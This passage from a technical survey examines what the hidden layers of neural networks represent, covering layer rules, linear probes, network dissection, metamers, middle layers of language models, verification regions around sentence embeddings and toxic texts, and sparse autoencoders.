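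On/off states do not follow the rule. Neurons a and b are both on for (1, 0) and for (4, 3), but in the second layer (1, 0) turns on c and (4, 3) turns on d. The two inputs split because the second layer depends on the values of a and b, not just on whether they are on. If we record the states of all layers up to a given depth, each new layer adds requirements, so it can split groups of inputs that share the same states but never merge them. Most of the mined rules for ACAS Xu and MNIST use the states of a single layer, and groups defined that way can split or merge from one layer to the next. This is consistent with the support of the ACAS Xu rules, which rose and fell from layer to layer.

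Depth does not raise the maximum coverage of a sufficient condition either. At any layer, including the input, the set of all values that lead to class 1 covers exactly the inputs in class 1. Depth can change how simple the condition is. In the four-neuron network, describing class 1 takes two inequalities at the input (x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2), one at the first layer (b < 2.5a), and a single neuron's state at the second (c on).

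Some merging is unavoidable in many image classifiers. No continuous function can map 784 pixels to 256 neurons without giving some different images the same values, but nothing guarantees that any two real digits are among them. For language models, exact merging may never happen at all. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a list of activations for each one. They proved that different prompts almost surely have different activations at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. The proof has three steps:

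1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their activations is an analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights hit it with probability zero.
2. For every pair of prompts, some choice of weights gives them different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. The vocabulary and the prompt length are limited, which leaves a finite number of pairs, and random starting weights separate all of them.
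3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot squeeze it onto such a thin set, so training preserves the separation.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU. It does not cover ReLU networks or models with weights rounded to a few digits. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between the activations of different prompts grew with depth, although this may partly reflect a larger scale of activations in later layers. Their program SIPIT recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying tokens at each position until the values match. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise notes that language models are invertible on actual text, although a transformer's components can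 map different arbitrary inputs to the same values.

For these models, the merging argument is true but not very informative, because each group contains only one prompt. A condition on a deep layer can therefore be broad only if it allows a range of values, as a box or a half-space does. The argument does not show whether such conditions become broader with depth.

### What linear probes measure

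Linear probes measure one way in which deeper layers might allow simpler conditions. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, began with a puzzle about information. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. With the label as X and two successive layers as Y and Z, the later layer cannot contain more information about the label than the earlier one. Yet the network reads its answer from the last layer. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that information also has to be in a usable form. A printout of an image file may contain everything in a photograph of a lion, but only the photograph will help someone who has to run.

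A probe tests how usable the information in a layer is. Alain and Bengio trained a probe for each layer and measured how often it predicted the wrong label. They probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, after each of its 16 blocks of layers.

| Point in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
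| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The error falls at every block except block 8, where it rises by one point. The later probes also had more channels as input, but this explains little of the drop, since 53 of the 63 points between the first and last block came between blocks with the same number of channels. A bigger problem is that Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number, which discards where in the picture it responded. This probably raises the error most in the early layers, whose maps have 28 by 28 positions, compared with 7 by 7 in the last ones.

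The fall in probe error, however large, does not show that the deeper layers represent concepts. In a small MNIST network that had not been trained, probe error fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers, so random weights followed by ReLU functions were enough to produce the effect. In a trained network, the probes predict the same labels the network was trained on, and training directly adjusts the network to make these labels easy to read from the last layer. Large networks can also memorise randomly shuffled labels, as Alain and Bengio mention. A linear classifier on the last layer of such a network can separate groups of training images that have nothing in common.

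Ten years later, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with more than 144,000 probes. Nearly 90,000 of them were on 15 general-purpose vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes used labels from 18 data sets. The best place to probe was most often in the last layer, but there were many exceptions. For the model DINOv2, the best location beat the last layer's output by 8.4 percentage points on Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings, compared with 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. Across data sets, the gain from choosing a better location rose with task difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). When Odonnat and colleagues corrupted the test images more severely, the best depth moved towards the input.

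They also probed a model before and after fine-tuning (continuing its training on the new data). Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers if the new images differed a lot from the original training data. After fine-tuning, it rose steadily towards the last layers. This largely explains Alain and Bengio's curve, because they tested networks on the task the networks had been trained for, which gives the last layer a built-in advantage.

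The position within a layer also mattered. The best probe used activations from the middle of the layer's feed-forward part in 64.8 percent of the 270 combinations of model and data set, and the layer's final output in only 5.9 percent. Some of this advantage may come from size, since the feed-forward part usually has more neurons than the output and gives the probe more numbers to combine.

#### Do the classes move apart?

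Broader meaning in deeper layers could also show up as inputs from the same class lying closer together. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* examined this in small networks with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For each layer, it reduced the activations to points on a two-dimensional map and measured how many of a point's nearest neighbours belonged to its class. This share generally increased towards the output. In the network for Japanese characters, however, two classes were each still split into separate clusters after the final layer, and two other classes moved closer to each other between the fully connected layers. The map distorts distances, so it is better evidence for the general trend than for individual details.

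Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such separation reflects real classes. For each class, they estimated how often each connection in the fully connected layers carries a large signal. They then compared these frequencies between classes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two classes have the same frequencies.

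| Network | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Correct labels, stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | not tested | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.000 | not tested | 0.121 | 0.034 |

The classes separated when networks trained on correct labels but hardly at all when they memorised shuffled ones, so the separation depends on regularities in the pictures. But the separation shrank by 66 to 83 percent for stylised versions of the same objects, which people can usually still recognise. The result also depended heavily on the measure used. Khaitan and Banerjee tried three alternatives, two of them based on activations alone, and none gave a consistent pattern. Some untrained networks appeared to separate the classes better than trained ones. A claim that classes separate with depth therefore needs to specify the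 distance measure, and preferably to hold for more than one.

### Counting neurons that detect nameable things

Probes combine all the neurons in a layer, so they cannot tell us whether any single neuron stands for something. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared individual units with 1,197 concepts that people had marked in images, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. A unit here is one filter that a convolutional network applies at every position of the picture. For each unit, the method works as follows:

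1. Run all images through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
2. Highlight these positions in each image.
3. Divide the area where the highlighting overlaps with a concept by the total area that either of them covers.
4. If this ratio is above 0.04 for some concept, count the unit as a detector of the concept with the highest ratio.

The threshold is low. If the highlighting and the concept cover areas of the same size, it is enough for less than 8 percent of the highlighting to lie on the concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of networks.

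Human ratings are better evidence. AlexNet, an early image classifier, was trained here to recognise kinds of places. People wrote short descriptions of what activates each unit, and other people judged whether the descriptions fitted. The table counts the units with a valid description and gives three of the six types. The last column gives the share of these units' automatic labels that people accepted.

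| Layer | Units | With a valid description | Colour | Texture | Object | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% |

With depth, object units rise from 2 to 45 percent of the layer, while colour units fall from 38 to 5 percent. This is probably the clearest evidence that deeper layers contain more of what people would call concepts. However, people could already describe 59 percent of the units in the first layer. The kind of meaning changes from colours to objects, while the share of units that have a meaning changes much less.

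Depth alone does not produce object detectors. Bau and colleagues also examined networks of the same design trained without human labels, for example to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. The fifth layers of these networks contained many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

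They then tested whether the individual neurons matter or only the layer as a whole. They randomly rotated the 256-dimensional space of the fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector dropped by 80 percent. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network's answers stay the same. A linear probe would also do just as well, so the number of concepts with a detector can fall without lowering probe accuracy.

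This matters when choosing between rules and probes, because the decision trees that mine layer rules examine one neuron at a time. They can benefit if a neuron corresponds to a concept, and they would probably need longer rules after a rotation. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, may have a similar effect to a rotation. In one comparison, it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

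A neuron labelled with a concept may not matter for the network's answer, either. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* switched off units in its small networks and found that neither how strongly a unit responds nor how specific it is to one class is enough to show its importance for the task. Counting the detectors in a layer therefore doesn't show whether the network uses them. To know that, we need a sufficient condition or an experiment that changes the neurons.

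### Different pictures with the same activations

All the evidence so far comes from collecting images and checking what a layer does with them. The opposite approach starts from the layer's activations and searches for other images that produce them.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took two unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and altered the source slightly until the network represented it like the guide. With φₖ for the activations at layer k, they looked for the image I that

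minimises ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖² while no pixel value differs from the source by more than δ.

They mostly set δ to 10 out of 255 brightness steps, a change people hardly notice. On Caffenet, an image classifier similar to AlexNet, they targeted a late fully connected layer for 100 random pairs. None of the altered images kept the source's class, and 95 percent received the guide's. In 71 percent of cases, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours at that layer. The new activations were statistically similar to those of ordinary photographs. Imitating the guide took larger, more visible changes in early layers than in deeper ones.

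A layer rule for the guide's class can still be sufficient if the altered image satisfies it. But interpreting the rule as "the picture shows a dog" is wrong for an image that still looks like a teapot. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a similar effect with ordinary attacks that aim only to change the label. At the last convolutional layer, most attacked images were unusually close to images of the wrong class, so the paper concludes that these activations are not robust codes for visual concepts.

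*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) offers the defence that the noise in such images is very unlikely to occur in natural ones, and that early layers preserve enough information to reconstruct most of the picture. The defence works if the inputs come from an ordinary camera, but not if an attacker can choose them.

#### Networks that ignore the evidence

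In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In the reverse case, a person sees a completely different object, but the network's output stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier whose layers are all invertible, so it discards no information before its last layer. That layer has as many numbers as the image. One number per class serves as that class's score, and the rest are not used for classification. Because the network can run backwards, they could combine the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and compute the image that produces this combination. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The paper's abstract states that the content of an image can change without a change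 in "the hidden activations", but in an invertible network this can be true only of the class scores.

The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, close to VGG-19's 28.7 percent. A network can therefore classify about as well as a standard one without merging any inputs until the last step. Even if similar images come together gradually in ordinary networks, accuracy doesn't require it. Jacobsen and colleagues also ran a version of Sabour's attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 and again gave very different images nearly the same scores.

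In a simpler task, Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100 percent accuracy, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier that used only the last-layer numbers ignored by the first did not make this mistake, so the last layer contained the necessary information, but the network had not learned to use it.

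They blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the training labels but not for using all the available evidence. They add a classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the network to make this impossible. They prove that the class scores then contain all the available information about the label, even for certain altered inputs. The proof assumes that the alteration does not make the ignored numbers more informative, but an attacker might use one that does.

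#### What people recognise

Jacobsen and colleagues matched the network's output, while Feather and colleagues matched its intermediate layers and tested the results on people. They started with random noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen stage were nearly the same as those of a natural image or sound. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to us. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's much more closely than those of random pairs of training examples matched each other, and the network gave it the same class as the original.

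For vision, 22 people sorted metamers from five networks into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and by the last stages they did little better than chance, while the networks still recognised the metamers as easily as real images. Five more networks trained on more data gave the same result with 21 people, as did two speech networks with 20. People also struggled to recognise late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels.

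Suppose a photograph of a dog satisfies a rule on a late layer, and would still satisfy it if its activations there changed slightly. Its metamer at that layer has almost the same activations, so it satisfies the rule too, no matter how many neurons the rule constrains. If people see only noise in the metamer, hardly any condition on this layer can guarantee that an input looks like a dog.

But the search starts from noise, so it finds some of the strangest images in the group. Real photographs with similar activations may still have something in common, and the object detectors in AlexNet suggest that they often do. The two kinds of evidence are compatible because the detector evidence concerns real photographs, while the search covers every possible image. A claim about meaning therefore needs to specify a set of inputs, as a claim about coverage does.

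Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise a metamer, other networks often could not either. The late stages therefore ignore some differences that are peculiar to one trained network, as well as those that the task allows it to ignore. Changes to the training or the architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images in every network they tested. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that training against adversarial examples gives representations from which one can approximately reconstruct the image. How much a late layer has in common with human perception depends on training as well as depth.

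### Middle layers in language models

A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its last layer has to serve that purpose. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier layers are better for other purposes. It used each layer to turn texts into lists of numbers, then compared the results on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The improvement averaged between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

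Their explanation is that middle layers discard noise but keep what matters. To measure this, they calculate how widely the tokens of a prompt spread out in a layer's space. Take the matrix of inner products between the tokens' activations, and divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The prompt entropy is then

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If all tokens point in the same direction, one share is 1 and the entropy is zero. If n tokens of equal length are all at right angles to each other, every share is 1/n and the entropy is log n. In Pythia, a family of models that process text from left to right, entropy dips in the middle layers. The dip grows during training and is deeper in larger models. BERT, which processes the whole text at once, has hardly any dip. Since Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers perform best in all the architectures they tested, compression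 can explain at most part of that advantage.

Skean and colleagues also attribute the pattern to left-to-right training, because four vision transformers trained without it were most accurate at their last layers, whereas AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, was most accurate in the middle. One model of this type is weak evidence, and newer results from Odonnat and colleagues suggest otherwise. They found that the last layer's feed-forward activations did as well as any other location on 8 of 18 data sets for AIM's successor, AIMv2, but on none for ViT, which was trained on labelled images. Skean and colleagues tested vision models only on ImageNet, and how closely a task resembles the training data seems to matter more than the order in which a model reads its input.

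Odonnat and colleagues confirmed the advantage of middle layers on nine newer language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages and found that the best depth was between 50 and 70 percent for all nine models. The table gives the average accuracy for four of them. The last two columns are for the same depth, but one uses the layer's final output and the other uses the normalised activations just before its feed-forward part.

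| Model | Last layer, output | 60% depth, output | 60% depth, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% |

Averaged over all nine models, moving from the last layer's output to the output at 60 percent depth gains only about 0.5 points. Reading the normalised activations there gains 2.4 points. Normalisation mainly rescales the values, so it can hardly add information. The gain plausibly arises because the probe averages over all tokens, and rescaling prevents a few tokens with very large activations from dominating that average. If so, much of the apparent improvement in content is a more convenient format, as in Alain and Bengio's example of the lion.

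The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new location, because Odonnat and colleagues chose it after seeing results on the same tasks. They tried an average of about 250 locations per model and task, so some would look good by chance. But the fixed location beat the last layer's output in 168 of 216 combinations of model and task, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

These tasks are better evidence for meaning than probes on ImageNet labels, because people defined the categories, such as topics and sentiments, and the models were not trained specifically to separate them. The results contradict the rule that a deeper layer is always more semantic. But each probe combines thousands of activations, so the results do not show that middle layers contain conditions a person could understand.

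### Choosing a layer

The merging argument is no reason to prefer the last hidden layer for a rule that a verifier must prove, because groups based on one layer's on/off states can split again. Gopinath and colleagues leave the choice of layer to the application. It makes sense to mine rules at several layers, compare their support on new data, and reject those that only restate the class scores.

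The last layers are the natural place to start for predicting the label a classifier was trained on. For other labels, or for drawings and damaged images, earlier layers are worth probing too. In a language model, the middle layers are a better first guess than the last ones, but the exact depth needs testing, because the best results came around 70 percent of the way through the layers in Qwen3 and near 50 percent in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

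The detector counts suggest that the best layer to examine depends on the question. In AlexNet, the fifth layer is the best place to check whether the network recognises objects, but texture units are more common in the second, third and fourth. The counts have to be repeated for a network that has learned a different task, because the same layer may contain different detectors.

Before claiming that a rule stands for something visible, such as the crossbar of a 7, one could generate metamers at several layers and use the deepest layer at which people still see the crossbar. The rules at that layer may cover fewer inputs than rules at deeper layers. An attacker who can supply the inputs is another reason to choose an earlier layer, since Sabour and colleagues had to change a picture more visibly to imitate another picture's activations at earlier layers.

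## Hidden-space regions and sparse features in language models

Every point in a robustness ball around an image is also an image. Text has no such ball, because a language model's input is a list of tokens, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Researchers can still draw a region around a text's numerical representation, either in its embedding (a list of numbers that represents the whole text) or in a hidden layer. But most points in such a region probably match no text, so it is unclear what we learn about texts from a proof that covers the whole region.

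### Regions around sentence embeddings

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They measured its effects on two tasks for which a chatbot's operator might want a guarantee: recognising questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that the chatbot can answer truthfully, and recognising medical questions. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, embeds each sentence, and a small ReLU network classifies it from 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the small network.

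They first drew an L-infinity ball around each of 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical questions. To measure coverage, they altered the same sentences, for example by adding typos or by repeating and deleting words, and counted how many altered sentences fell inside a ball. They then tried regions based on rewordings. For each sentence, they generated a few rewordings, rotated the axes to get a tighter fit, and drew the smallest box around the embeddings of the sentence and its rewordings.

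| Regions | Proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, balls of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, balls of radius 0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, boxes around word changes | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions, balls of radius 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions, balls of radius 0.05 | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions, boxes around rephrasings | 61.57% | 28.74% |

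(Marabou did the proofs, except for the smallest balls, where Casadio and colleagues used a less precise verifier, ERAN.)

Almost all of the smallest balls are provable, but almost all of them contain no altered sentences. The 989 medical balls together contain only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences, although every altered sentence is a variant of one at the centre of a ball. Boxes around rewordings are provable more often than the larger balls and contain more of the altered sentences. For the robot questions, the boxes and the larger balls have about the same average volume, so the improvement comes from the shape.

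The last column also counts regions that the verifier could not prove, so it overstates how many sentences have a guarantee. In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues seem to have counted only proved boxes. They added rewordings by the language model Vicuna, discarded those whose embeddings differed too much from the original's, and trained the classifier against attacks inside the boxes. The verifier then proved 73 percent of the medical boxes, and the proved ones contained 71 percent of the altered sentences. For the robot questions, both shares were about 22 percent.

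These two shares are suspiciously close in all their experiments. We would expect this if they had counted the same altered sentences that they used to build the boxes, since a box always contains the sentences used to build it. The descriptions of the two sets suggest that they did. If so, the 71 percent is not evidence that the boxes cover new rewordings. The experiment in the table is a fairer test, because typos make up five of the 11 types of change counted for the robot questions and were not used to build the word boxes. But it also used only variants of sentences at the centre of a region, and no questions written by other people.

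A box can also include sentences that don't belong there, because automatic rewordings sometimes change the meaning. Vicuna turned "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding a lost object. Two people checked 290 altered sentences. For Vicuna's versions of the robot questions, one judged the original label still right in 78 percent of cases and the other in 70 percent. They often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, so the correct label is uncertain for some of them.

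Casadio and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the embedding error, which is the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. The highest value they found was three boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09 percent. Among proved boxes alone, it was three out of about 744, or 0.4 percent. However, the measure counts only variants of sentences that the data set assigns to the other class. It misses a robot question that Vicuna reworded into something else, even though the box was built to include the reworded sentence.

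### Boxes around toxic texts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) draw regions in the last hidden layer of guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic texts through each. The hidden state for each text is a point h with 768 coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama. They define toxicity as the smallest box around these points, again with rotated axes. A classifier passes if it labels every point in the box as toxic.

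Only one step of the network remains after this layer, so the proof takes one line of arithmetic. The classifier's score is σ(z), with z = w·h + b and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since σ always rises with z, the lowest score in the box is where z is lowest. Inside a box, each coordinate hᵢ can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ regardless of the others, so we can minimise each term wᵢhᵢ separately. If wᵢ is positive, the minimum is at lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, it is at uᵢ. Therefore

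z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

If σ(z_min) is above the classifier's threshold, the whole box is labelled toxic. Otherwise, the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample.

Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has two coordinates, that z = 2h₁ − h₂, and that the threshold is 0.5, so a text counts as toxic if z is positive. Two toxic texts have the hidden states (0.2, 0) and (3, 1), which give z = 0.4 and z = 5, so the classifier labels both correctly. The box around them runs from 0.2 to 3 in h₁ and from 0 to 1 in h₂, and z_min is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. This minimum occurs at the counterexample (0.2, 1), which combines the first coordinate of one text with the second of the other. There may be no text with this hidden state.

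Every set of boxes that Kezins and colleagues tried failed in this sense, whether it was one box around all the texts or several smaller boxes around clusters. They report one result for each set, so some boxes within a set may have passed. The result was the same for two thresholds, one that balances the two kinds of error and one just low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set.

#### Does a failing point match a real text?

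Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failing corners back into text. They attribute this to the hidden state compressing the whole text. It seems more likely that most corners are not the hidden state of any text. Compression may not be the main obstacle, since different prompts almost surely have different activations in the models covered by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem.

Kezins and colleagues checked whether the failures were real by running the classifiers directly on the 10,000 toxic texts. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below both thresholds. The classifiers therefore misclassify real toxic texts, and the single boxes had to fail because they contain these texts. But this also means the boxes were not needed to find the errors.

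The failures were almost certain because the lower threshold was the lowest of 100 scores. On average, about one in 101 new texts from the same source will score below that, or about 100 in 10,000. The case of the smaller boxes is less clear because the clustering method leaves out isolated texts. A misclassified text may be among those left out, so the failing corner might not match any real text.

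#### How many toxic texts a box contains

Kezins and colleagues also built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on the remaining 100. GPT-2's box contained 83 percent of these, but Llama's contained 23 percent. Splitting Llama's box into smaller ones raised this to at most 28 percent. They attribute the difference to the larger model spreading its representations of harm over a much wider area.

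The number of coordinates explains much of the difference. On any one coordinate, a new text has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier texts. If the coordinates were independent, a new text would have an 86 percent chance of staying within the range on all 768 of GPT-2's coordinates, and a 44 percent chance on all 4,096 of Llama's. GPT-2's result is close to the 86 percent expected. Llama's result of 23 percent is lower than expected, perhaps because the rotation was fitted to the same texts as the box, which matters more with more coordinates. It is therefore weak evidence about how Llama represents toxicity.

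GPT-2's box has the opposite problem. The reported precision of 56 percent implies that it also contained at least 44 of 100 harmless texts. A proof that the classifier labels the whole box as toxic would have guaranteed a false alarm for each of them.

We can also find a sufficient condition at this layer without a box. The classifier labels a text toxic exactly when z is above a fixed value, so the half-space where z is above that value is sufficient by definition. Like "c on" in the four-neuron network, this condition only restates the answer. The operator of a guardrail needs to know whether toxic texts reliably end up in that half-space. This depends on all the earlier layers, which Kezins and colleagues leave out of the proof.

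### Gaussian regions

A box treats its remotest corner as seriously as its centre. As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues fitted Gaussian (normal) distributions to the hidden states of the toxic texts, using one for BERT and a mixture of three for each of the other models. If h has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z is normal too, with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. For a threshold τ, the share of the distribution that the classifier labels as toxic is

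1 − Φ((t − m)/s), where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ))

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mixture, we take the weighted average. Kezins and colleagues call the result certified coverage, although it is a share of a fitted distribution and not of a data set.

| Classifier | Gaussian coverage, balanced threshold | Gaussian coverage, lower threshold | Toxic test texts caught, balanced threshold |
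|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |

(Llama's two thresholds are identical.)

The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but the first and last columns differ by as much as 31 points, so the distribution is a poor guide to how many real toxic texts the classifier catches. Even BERT's 100 percent is not a guarantee, because a normal distribution has infinite tails, so the figure must be rounded. One of the 10,000 texts also scored 0.070, below the lower threshold of 0.13. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues also had to ignore correlations between coordinates, because estimating them would require far more than 10,000 texts.

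BERT's jump from 55 to 100 percent implies that the average of the fitted distribution corresponds to a score of about 0.5, barely above the balanced threshold of 0.48. A slight change to that threshold would therefore change the result a lot.

### Sparse features and transcoders

None of these regions tells a reader what a hidden state means. Sparse autoencoders are meant to make hidden states readable. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that takes a hidden state h, computes a much longer list of features f, and reconstructs h from them:

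f = φ(W₁h + b₁), and W₂f + b₂ ≈ h.

Training encourages the function φ to set nearly all features to zero. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same form, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it imitates the computation of a layer's feed-forward part by predicting that part's output from its input.

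An active feature is appealing because it has a label that people can read, but unlike a layer property, it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's output. If the label describes what a text means, the feature should usually stay active when someone rewords the text.

#### Overlap inside a box of rewordings

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They took sentences from Wikipedia and picked one word in each that has many meanings. They changed the text before that word, either by replacing one word with a synonym or by having a language model paraphrase the whole sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 that share m features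 have an index of m/(40 − m), so sharing half of them gives 0.33.

The table shows the average over all layers of each model.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full paraphrase | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
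| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, this means that about 11 of the 20 features remain after one synonym and fewer than five after a full paraphrase.

These overlaps are the lowest found in a box of hidden states, not the overlaps for actual rewordings. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the hidden states of all its variants, drew the smallest box around them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. That point may combine coordinates from several variants, like the failing corner in the toxicity example. The real variants, which are also in the box, may keep many more features. The abstract's claim that minor rewordings flip the dominant features is therefore stronger than the evidence. The paper's opening example, in which three of eight features remain, also comes from a point inside a box, not from the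 reworded sentence itself.

#### Features that provably remain

A search gives no guarantee, so Ladner and Althoff also compute the range of each feature's strength over the whole box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. For a smaller example with a top two, suppose feature A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6 and C from 2 to 4. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B is not guaranteed to stay in the top two.

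For an autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the method guarantees that two or three of the top 20 features survive everywhere in the box. The true number may be higher because, as in bound propagation, the extreme values may never occur together.

Ladner and Althoff suggest that the language model itself may be the cause. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of the rewordings that replaced only one word with a synonym, and a faithful set of features should change when the model's computation does. This is a fair point, but the prediction stayed the same for the other 79 percent. Some synonyms may also have changed the meaning of the sentence, since a dictionary synonym does not fit every context. Ladner and Althoff do not report a human check of their rewordings like the one by Casadio and colleagues.

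### Certified faithfulness

Features could also be stable for a bad reason. An autoencoder that always activated the same 20 features would score a perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also ask how well the autoencoder reproduces the hidden state. They call it δ-equivalent to the model on a box H if

for every h in H: no coordinate of h differs from its reconstruction by more than δ.

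For a transcoder, the condition compares the transcoder's output with that of the feed-forward part. A proof gives an upper bound on the true worst error and an attack gives a lower bound, just as the two methods bound the radius of a robust ball from both sides. Checking one sentence at one layer took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proved bound on the autoencoder's error was below 1. Both the proved bound and the largest error found were higher in later layers, so the verifier's imprecision cannot be the only reason the bound increased. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of possible errors across each box. This reduced the median proved bound by about 90 percent, to around 50, and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The retrained autoencoder was somewhat less accurate on the original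 sentences.

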